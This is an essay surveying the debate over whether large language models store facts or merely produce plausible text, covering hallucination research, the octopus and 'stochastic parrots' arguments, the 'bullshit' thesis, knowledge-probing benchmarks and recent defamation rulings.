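# Are large language models fact machines or producers of plausible language?

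## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they write the AI summaries that appear above many search results. People often ask these products factual questions. The replies are fluent, and a false reply usually reads like a true one. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have disagreed about whether LLMs are fact machines that sometimes fail or producers of plausible language that is often right. Much of the disagreement comes from vagueness about how LLMs work.

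### From a question to an answer

An LLM takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Ordinary software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Review of language models*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford's CS 221M, uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in". The first run produces "Paris", and later runs add "the", "city" and "of". The same loop can produce a whole essay, and it doesn't look up the tower's location in a map or other outside source.

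The most likely next token may not be the fact a reader wants. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives the probabilities that Pythia-1B, a small, older research model, computes for the next token after "Madrid is located in". "The" gets 0.499, "Spain" 0.079 and "a" 0.069, with "southern" and "northern" at about 0.02 each. "The" is a reasonable continuation, since "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is both good English and true. But the probabilities measure how text tends to continue, and geography affects them only as far as it affects the text. The output also depends on the sampling rule. This model will write "the" every time if the software always takes the most likely token, but "Spain" about once in thirteen tries if the software samples in proportion to the probabilities.

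*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the two nested loops needed for a conversation. The inner loop samples tokens until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the system's. Shanahan calls the network on its own the "bare-bones" LLM and complains, with reason, that people use "LLM" for both the network and the whole product.

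"Plausible" here means likely to come next, given the model's training text. A plausible statement may be true or false. Shanahan (2022) compares two prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models*. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" leads to "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction leads to "the Shire". The network performs the same operation for both, although the first completion is true of the real world and the second is true only in a novel.

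A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, a definition close to the one in OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). In the research paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. For any person, 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

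### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text. At each position, they slightly adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty they minimise is called cross-entropy. OpenAI notes that the sentences in the collection are not labelled true or false. Any facts the network learns are called parametric knowledge, meaning information in the weights rather than in the prompt or in text fetched by a tool.

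A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. This changes the same weights that hold the parametric knowledge. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) objects to the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, training put part of the political censorship into the weights, while separate filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite further replies. After training, the developers freeze the weights, so ordinary use does not alter them.

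In retrieval, the product searches the web or a document collection at the moment of use, adds what it finds to the model's input, and runs the token loop over this longer text. An answer produced without retrieval is called closed-book. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of questions about current knowledge, in which search results improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% over the same model without them. GPT-4 is an old model, but the comparison is clean because the weights were the same throughout. Retrieval gives a model better text to continue from but doesn't guarantee that the continuation will stick to that text.

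### Rival descriptions, and the questions they run together

Some people describe an LLM as a store of facts, something like an encyclopaedia that replies in sentences. The main rival view is that an LLM produces plausible language, and that its output is true when the likely thing to write happens to be true. Others call it a reasoning engine, a phrase used by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and value it for what it does with information rather than what it recalls. Still others, including Lin, call it a simulator, which can talk like many kinds of speaker, and perform many tasks as they would, without being any of them.

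Most of the slogans are for the view that LLMs produce plausible language: "glorified autocomplete", "stochastic parrots", "bullshit generators". Lin is fair to the people who coined them, noting that "stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a general theory of what LLMs are only when other people repeated it without the rest of the argument.

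The descriptions "fact machine" and "producer of plausible language" often answer different questions, even though they appear to conflict. They may be about what training rewards, what the weights contain, or what the finished system is good for. People can easily treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, but the evidence suggests that this inference is unreliable.

Pretraining rewards likely continuations, but the weights may still contain facts. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such facts and tried to rewrite them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their best-known case, in which they traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to the middle layers of the model GPT-J. After they edited the weights, the model placed the tower in Rome and gave advice to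 fly there to see it. That looks a good deal like a stored fact, but the same research also gives some support to the view that models produce plausible language. Meng and colleagues warn that a model will "guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence", and that this may limit its use as a source of facts.

Knowing what a model's weights contain also doesn't settle what a system is good for. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which GPT-4 alone beat doctors with conventional resources by 16 points on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use GPT-4 beat the same control group by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. In a later trial with the same cases, doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians were 82–85% accurate, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin credits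 the workflow, and the first trial at least is hard to explain any other way, because the doctors had access to the same medical knowledge but their diagnoses gained little of its benefit.

### Lin's four distinctions

Lin proposes four distinctions for keeping such questions apart. The first is between the training objective and the deployed system. Developers obtained the weights through next-token prediction, but the product adds post-training, standing instructions, search and other tools, and sometimes a loop that feeds the results of one step into the next. His example is GeneGPT, a system that lets a model call genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark where LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The tools may not explain the whole gap, because the systems did not all use the same model.

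A learned distribution also differs from any single sample. Someone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday once would have seen one definite date, not the other dates it could have given. The distribution includes rare and odd continuations, which people overlook when they complain that LLMs can only write "the average of the internet." Lin argues that bland output mostly reflects cautious sampling settings and post-training, both of which developers choose.

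Lin divides memory into parametric, contextual and external types. Parametric memory is the lossy compression of the training data encoded in the model's weights. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation so far and any retrieved documents, and it lasts only as long as the material fits in the model's input window. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and databases that the product keeps outside the model and copies into the input when needed. If a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the name very likely came from a stored profile, since last week's chat with that user did not change the weights.

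The last distinction, between competence and agency, is the most contentious. Lin wants to credit LLMs with doing many tasks well without crediting them with beliefs, desires or intentions. That seems sensible as a method, because one can test how reliably a system names capital cities without first deciding whether it believes anything. But Lin also states flatly that these systems lack human-like understanding and consciousness, then concludes that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand. If that conclusion is right, the framework cannot support his earlier claim. Shanahan is more careful. He thinks the word "belief" fits a bare-bones LLM poorly, but fits gradually better as a system gains vision, tools and perhaps a body it can use to check things.

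### A false dispute about autocomplete

Suppose someone says that a chatbot is just autocomplete, so it could give last night's football score only by luck. A friend replies that it gave her the score this morning, with a link, so it plainly isn't autocomplete. The first person is talking about the training objective and weights that were fixed before the match, while the friend means a deployed product that searched the web and generated its answer from what it found. Both are right, and their disagreement ends once they say which thing they mean. How far to trust the same product with its search turned off is still a real question, but calling it "just autocomplete" doesn't help them ask it.

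Calling a language model "just" autocomplete is misleading even when it refers only to the bare network. Kalai and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. From a purely statistical point of view, then, describing a model as autocomplete is as uninformative as saying that people speak one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to fitting a model to the distribution of language, an explanation that would apply equally to a model that produced a whole page at once. They set aside questions of computation, however, and accept that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

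Shanahan's earlier paper claimed that a bare-bones LLM does not "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Readers took him to be dismissing the whole technology. He replied that his point was about usage, and that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for an LLM's output, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing.

### Why the choice of words matters

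People act on these descriptions. Lin cites studies in which some users think a model is searching for an answer when it is generating one. Such users have little reason to check a fluent answer. Courts have had to decide who is speaking when a chatbot produces a falsehood, and whether anyone should have believed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible.

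Defamation cases deal more directly with whether to treat a model's output as fact or as plausible text. In response to a user, ChatGPT generated a false claim that the American radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court reasoned that OpenAI's warnings of inaccuracy would keep a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact, and it also found no negligence.

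A year later the Regional Court of Munich took a very different view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely tied two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, noting that they made claims found in none of the linked sources. Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect* adds that the court worried the victims would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, because the cited websites had never made the accusations. The Munich order is a temporary injunction under German law and concerns a different product, so it does not strictly contradict the Georgia ruling.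 Still, the idea that readers should not take such text as fact helped the company in Georgia but did not help Google in Munich.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports a third case, which a Delaware judge allowed to proceed in July 2026. To show that the falsehoods had spread widely, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's own AI, which gave the number of users who had received them as 2,843,917. Google replied that he could not call the AI unreliable about him and then rely on it for this figure. The judge declined to settle the point at so early a stage, when the court must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Lin's division of memory suggests how one might settle it. Frozen weights cannot keep a running count of users, so the figure is evidence only if the product had copied usage logs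 into the model's input, and is otherwise just a plausible number.

Academic publishers describe LLMs in their rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that LLMs can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and SAGE warns that a training cut-off may leave a model's knowledge incorrect or incomplete. Lin objects that such language ignores retrieval, tools and checking. This is a little harsh, since both warnings are true as worded. He grants that the policies rightly stress disclosure and the verification of citations. His stronger point is that they warn about copied passages but pay less attention to uncredited paraphrase and borrowed structure, which are easy to miss if one thinks of an LLM as a lookup table. The wording may not make much difference yet. In one analysis that Lin cites, roughly 70% of journals had adopted an AI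 policy, and there was no detectable difference in AI-assisted writing between journals with a policy and those without.

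## The case that they produce plausible language

The argument that language models produce plausible text, and nothing better than that, is older than ChatGPT. By 2019 researchers were writing that models such as Google's BERT "understand" how sentences relate, or that they "recall factual knowledge". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, replied that such phrases are gross overclaims if they describe anything like what a person does. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

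### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A related set of pairs, C, links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts and can be tested for truth against a model of the world. Training text supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on nothing else lacks the signal to learn M or C, however much text it gets.

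Their octopus thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English and cannot see the islands taps the cable. It is very good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply and A is satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send and the bear eats A.

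Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in response to the same question. Bender and Koller would not count this as a refutation. They argue that people constantly form new intents, so an octopus without understanding would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that memorising pairs is the only alternative to understanding. A system could instead learn general patterns, and experiments on abstraction can test whether LLMs do this.

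In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, without running any of them, and then asking it to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which give the expected output for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. That condition looks unnecessary, because a model that must predict the expected value in a unit test will do better if it can work out what the program returns, even if nobody tells it that it is looking at a test. Ordinary prose has similar passages, such as a sum followed by its answer. Text that is "only form" may therefore carry a good deal of indirect information about things outside it.

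The argument is also narrower than people tend to assume. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. They say their argument does not apply to systems trained on data that also mark relations of meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Post-training on correct answers seems to provide such data, so the argument fits a freshly pretrained network better than a chatbot. Its conclusion is also about meaning, not accuracy. As they note, speakers can mean something and be mistaken. An octopus could also reliably send "Paris is in France" without understanding it.

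Bender and Koller's experimental evidence comes from BERT. It scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until other researchers balanced the word cues across right and wrong answers by adding examples that negated part of the originals. Its score then fell to chance. It did significantly worse than chance on an inference test built to defeat shortcuts based on overlapping words. BERT is small and old, but a good score may still not show understanding. Bender and Koller are less convincing on what would change their minds. They admit that a model trained on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them if it translated as well as models trained on paired translations. Then they suggest that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. If they can say this about any task once a model succeeds at it, no success could count as evidence against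 their view.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) took up the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as part of a wider case against building ever larger models. They cite an estimate that one training procedure, with an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that text from the web overrepresents the views of people with power, and that developers collect more of it than anyone can document. They also think that trying to raise benchmark scores draws effort away from research on understanding.

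"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls this a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random. The surrounding argument is largely about readers, who interpret language by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, even when a text has no speaker. Bender and colleagues reproduce GPT-3's answers to questions about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenaries. The model supplied a year of birth for the group's leader, a seat in parliament and a string of military commands. The answers read as if someone had looked the man up, and a reader can't tell from the style which details to doubt.

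Fluency can do harm even when a person wrote the original text. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues connect such harms to accountability, because synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being responsible for its truth. They also propose accountability as a way to tell whether a system has communicative intent. This is an odd test of intent, because the Munich ruling against Google presumably didn't change how its model writes.

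The "stochastic parrot" slogan combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that a pretrained network has no communicative intent, follows fairly directly from how developers train it. The second, that the network stitches together sequences it has seen, is a claim about mechanism, and experiments could show it to be false even if the network had no intent. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also does not deny that LLMs retain information. Among the dangers it lists is that people can extract personal details from a model's training data, and that larger models are more susceptible. A model that can reproduce those details is partly a store of facts.

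### The bullshit thesis

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, give the most systematic philosophical version of the view in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use "bullshit" as a technical term taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose definition is quoted at length in a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. On Frankfurt's definition, liars care what the truth is because they want to lead people away from it, while bullshitters conceal that the truth of what they say is of no central interest to them. Bullshit "need not be false". For example, a student who bluffs through an essay on a book he hasn't read may get everything right.

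The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. Its goal, so far as it has one, is human-like text.
3. ChatGPT cannot itself be concerned with truth, although its designers made it to produce text that looks as if it aims at truth.
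4. So ChatGPT's output is bullshit.

The conclusion covers true outputs as well as false ones, since ChatGPT produces both in the same way, without regard for truth. This is also why Hicks and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination", which suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. On their view, the system was not designed to represent the world at all.

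Frankfurt seems to have wavered on whether bullshit requires an intent to deceive. He often treats indifference to truth as enough, but in one place he says that the bullshitter must be trying to deceive people about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. Their example of the soft kind is Frankfurt's story about Fania Pascal, who told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she wasn't trying to deceive him about her expertise. Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They are more tentative about the hard kind, because it requires ChatGPT to have intentions, which its design might give it.

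Hicks and colleagues argue that connecting the model to a reliable database does not cure the problem. Training the model on the database shifts its probabilities, so its output resembles the database more often but is not guaranteed to repeat it. If the model consults the database while answering, it writes its query as it writes everything else, by producing text that looks like a query. It can request the wrong information or misread the result. They cite tests in which GPT-4, connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, improved only moderately and often struggled to put problems in a form the software could use. In their view, the model uses a database to make its replies more convincing, not to convey the information in it.

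The failures were real, but the systems are now old and still showed a moderate improvement. Search results helped GPT-4 a good deal on FreshQA. People also write bad database queries and misread the answers, and nobody concludes from this that they don't care about the truth. Hicks and colleagues have shown that a database does not guarantee true answers. To show that the answers are produced with as little regard for truth as before, they would need to show that correcting an entry in the database leaves the answers unchanged.

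Drawing on the history of linguistics, Alvarado (2024) similarly concludes in *What Large Language Models Know* that even the true sentences an LLM produces are true accidentally, because the system has no way to seek or check the truth. LLMs rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, and words from similar contexts get similar lists. In one such set, the words closest to "queen" include "princess", "lady" and "Elizabeth", but nothing in the lists connects these words to the things they refer to.

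Pythia-1B can complete the sentence about Madrid with "Spain" because many people have written that Madrid is in Spain, and they wrote it because it is true. The model's connection to the facts is indirect and fragile, but "accidentally" is too strong a word for how it gets the answer right.

### Dream machines and fiction machines

Some people who build LLMs describe them in much the same way, but more affectionately. In a December 2023 post, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do." He called them "dream machines" and explained that a prompt starts the dream, the model's "hazy recollection" of its training documents steers it, and the result is usually useful (reproduced in Willison, 2023). In his account, people speak of hallucination only when the output is false, although the model is doing what it always does.

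The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports his contrast between LLMs and search engines. In Karpathy's terms, an LLM dreams 100% of the time and has a hallucination problem, while a search engine dreams 0% of the time and has a creativity problem, since it can only return what already exists. Search engines now generate text too, which dates the contrast, but it still works for the underlying techniques.

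Karpathy adds that an assistant is more than the bare model and that developers should fix its hallucinations, a qualification that people who quote him often leave out. According to The Decoder, the methods he mentions include retrieval, comparing several answers to the same question for inconsistencies, chains of verification, and reading the model's uncertainty from its internal activity. The last method is hard to reconcile with a pure dream machine, because it works only if the network's internal state differs between answers it is likely to get right and answers it is likely to get wrong. The same token loop produces true and false sentences, as Karpathy says, but the network's internal activity may still differ between them.

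The machine-learning researchers Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf, who borrow their imagery from the stories of Jorge Luis Borges, prefer the phrase "fiction machine". The phrase suits Shanahan's example of Frodo going to the Shire, where the right continuation is whatever belongs in the story, but it fits Neil Armstrong walking on the Moon less well. A model can handle the sentence about Armstrong as if it were fiction, but most of the people who wrote the training text did not mean it as fiction, and their reasons for naming Armstrong shaped the model's probabilities.

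### Whether a system without aims can be indifferent

One objection to the bullshit thesis is that indifference is an attitude, so a system without attitudes cannot be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, argues that calling an LLM indifferent to truth is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

Hicks and colleagues have an answer, because their definition of soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. If ChatGPT is not an agent, they say, then it has no attitude towards truth, and so its output is at least soft bullshit. But this makes the category very broad, since a pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, and nobody would call its sums bullshit. Humphries's *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* shows where the difficulty arises. It describes bullshit first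 as anything "produced without regard for the truth", and then as an utterance "where the speaker doesn't care about what the truth is". A calculator meets the first description but not the second, which requires a speaker.

The natural defence of the calculator is that its makers cared about getting sums right. That may well be correct, but then the verdict on ChatGPT also depends on its makers, and on how far they train and test it for accuracy. The linguist Mark Liberman comes close to this view on Language Log when he suggests that people see such systems as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One of his readers instead attributes the deception to the audience, since people readily fool themselves about what a chatbot is doing. Bender and colleagues had said something similar about coherence.

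The objectors don't always follow their own rule. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* claims that a model cannot care about truth but the framework it operates in can, for example if engineers add retrieval and formal verification. By the post's own reasoning, a framework can't care about anything either. This inconsistency doesn't undermine the post's practical advice, which is to judge a system by whether it has access to checkable knowledge and whether someone can audit its output.

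Another reply, Fisher's (2024) *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, appeared in the same journal as the original paper. It argues that LLMs need not bullshit if they have appropriate guardrails, and that how prone a model is to bullshit depends on its particular make-up, as it does with human speakers. On this view, each LLM has to be judged separately. Fisher also notes that philosophers disagree about what bullshit is. Some define it as speaking without adequate evidence, others as speaking with indifference towards inquiry or too little concern for the audience. Under the first definition, a model that answers from a good document might not be bullshitting, while the same model answering from its weights might be.

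The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit" to "hallucination", partly because treating programs as agents may shift blame away from their users and programmers. That worry is reasonable, but "bullshit" is a strange remedy for it, since "bullshitter" is a word for a person. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did not need either term to decide who was to blame.

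### From plausibility to insensitivity

All these arguments depend on the inference that LLMs are insensitive to truth because developers train them to produce plausible text. The inference holds if "insensitive" means only that pretraining does not reward truth as such. It also holds, though rather trivially, if the word means that a neural network has no feelings about truth. But most readers will take it to mean that the truth makes no difference to an LLM's output, which does not follow from how LLMs are trained.

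Suppose engineers train a system to predict the readings of a city's thermometers, and score it only against those readings, not the actual temperature. A good system will still track the temperature, because the readings mostly depend on it. It will also reproduce the error of a thermometer that hangs in direct sun. Facts likewise influence what people write, but people also write jokes, novels, myths and lies. This suggests that an LLM will track the truth where many informed people have written about a subject and agree, but not where little has been written, as with Kalai's birthday, or where most writers make the same mistake.

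Evidence could refute the claim that models are insensitive to truth, provided that its defenders say in advance what they mean by "plausible". If it means whatever the model assigns a high probability, every correct answer will count as merely plausible and no result could count against the claim. They need a measure independent of the model, such as how often a claim appears in the training text, or how believable it seems to people who don't know the answer. Researchers could then test the model on pairs of true and false statements that match on this measure. An insensitive model would favour the true statement no more often than chance, so a model that reliably favoured it would refute the claim, most clearly if the false statement were a popular myth that appears in print more often than its correction.

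Another test of whether a model is indifferent to truth is whether it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Kalai's birthday instead, as an indifferent system would. A model would provide evidence against indifference if its internal signals separated its right answers from equally fluent wrong ones, and if it declined to answer when those signals pointed to an error. Researchers have since proposed a "Bullshit Index" to try to measure indifference.

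A third kind of evidence comes from questions whose answers no one has written down. Hicks and colleagues quote the researchers Shah and Bender, who claim that a language model gets arithmetic right only when it happens to combine relevant strings from its training data, without reasoning. This looks wrong for current systems, which have solved mathematics problems that were not in their training text. Plausible wrong answers to such problems vastly outnumber right ones, so choosing an answer for its plausibility alone would rarely give the right one. But success in mathematics doesn't show that the same model is reliable about birthdays.

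Hicks and colleagues say that "bullshit" is a more accurate way of predicting how these systems behave. But if a model is equally indifferent to truth in every output, that indifference can't be used to predict that it will nearly always put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and usually get an obscure person's birthday wrong. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that a network has no concern for truth.

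## The case that they are stores of facts

LLMs are much better on some subjects than on others, and a simple explanation is that their weights hold some facts and lack others. Researchers were testing this idea well before ChatGPT.

### Filling in the blank

A knowledge base stores facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and returns the third item when given the first two. To build one from ordinary text, engineers need a chain of programs that find the names, work out who or what each name refers to, and extract the relation between them. Errors accumulate along the way. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether one could skip these steps and query a language model directly.

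Their test turns each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words. They define a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the gap correctly. They tested the models without further training and used only facts with one-word answers.

BERT-large, the best of the models, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of a set of 34,039 facts from Wikidata. A conventional extraction program scored only slightly higher, at 33.8%, even though Petroni and colleagues had given it sentences that stated the facts and extra help with matching names. The result surprised them. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT-large's score varied widely between relations. It scored 1.4% on dates of birth. Where a subject can have many right answers, as with the countries that Kenya has diplomatic relations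 with, it scored 24.3%, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", it scored 74.5%, compared with 1.8% for the most common answer. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the weights held particular facts, although it covers only 937 facts and two relations.

Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned only which names occur together. Even so, an association that reliably produces "Florence" after "Dante was born in" does, in a sense, store his birthplace. It would store it poorly if it also produced "Florence" after "Dante died in", since he died in Ravenna.

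They also argue that their scores are a lower bound, because another wording might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed. Some evidence supports this. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that more varied prompts significantly improved BERT's scores, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) adds that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate models trained to predict the next word. But the lower-bound argument counts a right answer to one wording as knowledge and blames a wrong answer to another on the question, even though a user who chooses the second wording still gets the wrong answer.

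### Closed-book exams

Filling gaps is an artificial task, so Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, used real questions from web searches and quiz websites. They took Google's T5, a model that had learned to restore missing stretches of text, and trained it further on pairs of questions and answers. It then had to answer new questions without any documents, as in a closed-book exam.

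| Percentage correct | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million weights | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| Similar large T5, with extra training on names and dates | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Best system that searched documents | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Larger models scored higher on every question set, and the best T5 slightly beat the systems that could consult documents on WebQuestions. In the extra training shown in the third row, the model restored names and dates deleted from Wikipedia sentences. This helped a good deal, which suggests that what developers train a model to predict affects which facts it retains.

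The automatic marking was also too strict. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. When the model was asked where the United States launches space shuttles, it named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the answer key listed only "Florida". After correcting for such cases and removing unanswerable questions, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, up from the mid-thirties under automatic marking.

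*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that closed-book question answering was still hard for BART, another model of the period. BART had trouble retaining details and using what it did retain to answer questions. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a fact is missing from the weights.

### The functional argument

Most closed-book questions don't give away their answers, so unless the model guesses luckily, the information in a right answer must come from its weights. This supports the functional argument, which is that a system that correctly answers a very wide range of factual questions holds those facts in whatever sense matters to a user. Someone who wants the capital of Mongolia needs the name "Ulaanbaatar", and it doesn't matter to her whether it came from a table or from billions of weights.

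Clues in the questions can't explain success across thousands of unrelated subjects, though some questions do contain them. Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's name alone suggests an Italian city, for example, and BERT-large gave Rome and Florence (the correct answer) about equal probability as his birthplace.

The argument doesn't require the model to contain a list of facts. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of every possible exchange. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that LLMs are not literally Blockheads. LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that isn't in their training data. The reply that an LLM is just autocomplete commits what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription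 fallacy", because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of the system.

The phrase "whatever sense matters to a user" is the weak point of the functional argument. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also judges LLMs by how their output functions, without attributing mental states to them, but its test is whether the system has grounds for writing as confidently as it does. "The capital of France is Paris" passes this test, but "Your package arrives Tuesday" fails it if the system has no access to tracking data, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. Users need right answers and some way to tell which answers are right, and the functional argument covers only the first need.

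### Whether an LLM knows anything

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that LLMs are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start from the observation that when Claude is asked for the capital of Spain, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that things that answer questions correctly usually know the answers, that things that know also believe, and so on, until they have attributed a whole mind to the LLM.

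At the second step, Cappelen and Dever argue against an imaginary man called Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question but denies that it knows the capital of Spain. They reply that people infer knowledge from correct answers all the time, and that exams would be pointless if they couldn't. If Adam accepts the inference for people but rejects it for Claude, he needs to explain why. His view also seems to make Claude's success an "unexplained fluke", which would leave him no reason to expect its next answer about geography to be right.

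They insist that this is an argument from evidence, so a merely possible counterexample such as the octopus can't defeat it. If a detective finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't make him less likely to be the murderer. That seems right, but Adam doesn't have to call Claude's success a fluke. The facts influence what people write, which in turn shapes the model's probabilities. This indirect link is enough to explain why Claude is often right about capitals and to predict that it will be right about others. Exams also work because examiners know roughly how human abilities go together. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that small changes in the wording of a task can make an LLM's performance fall sharply, so a correct answer may be weaker evidence of ability in an LLM than in a student.

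Knowledge normally requires justification, and it isn't obvious what justification an LLM could have for saying that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever deny that the model was told this by its training text, because a model that doesn't yet understand English can't be told anything in English. They tentatively suggest that an LLM believes what it is disposed to say, and that the disposition is itself evidence for the belief. They compare this to a native speaker's sense of grammar, which also comes from long exposure and which people trust without being able to state the rules.

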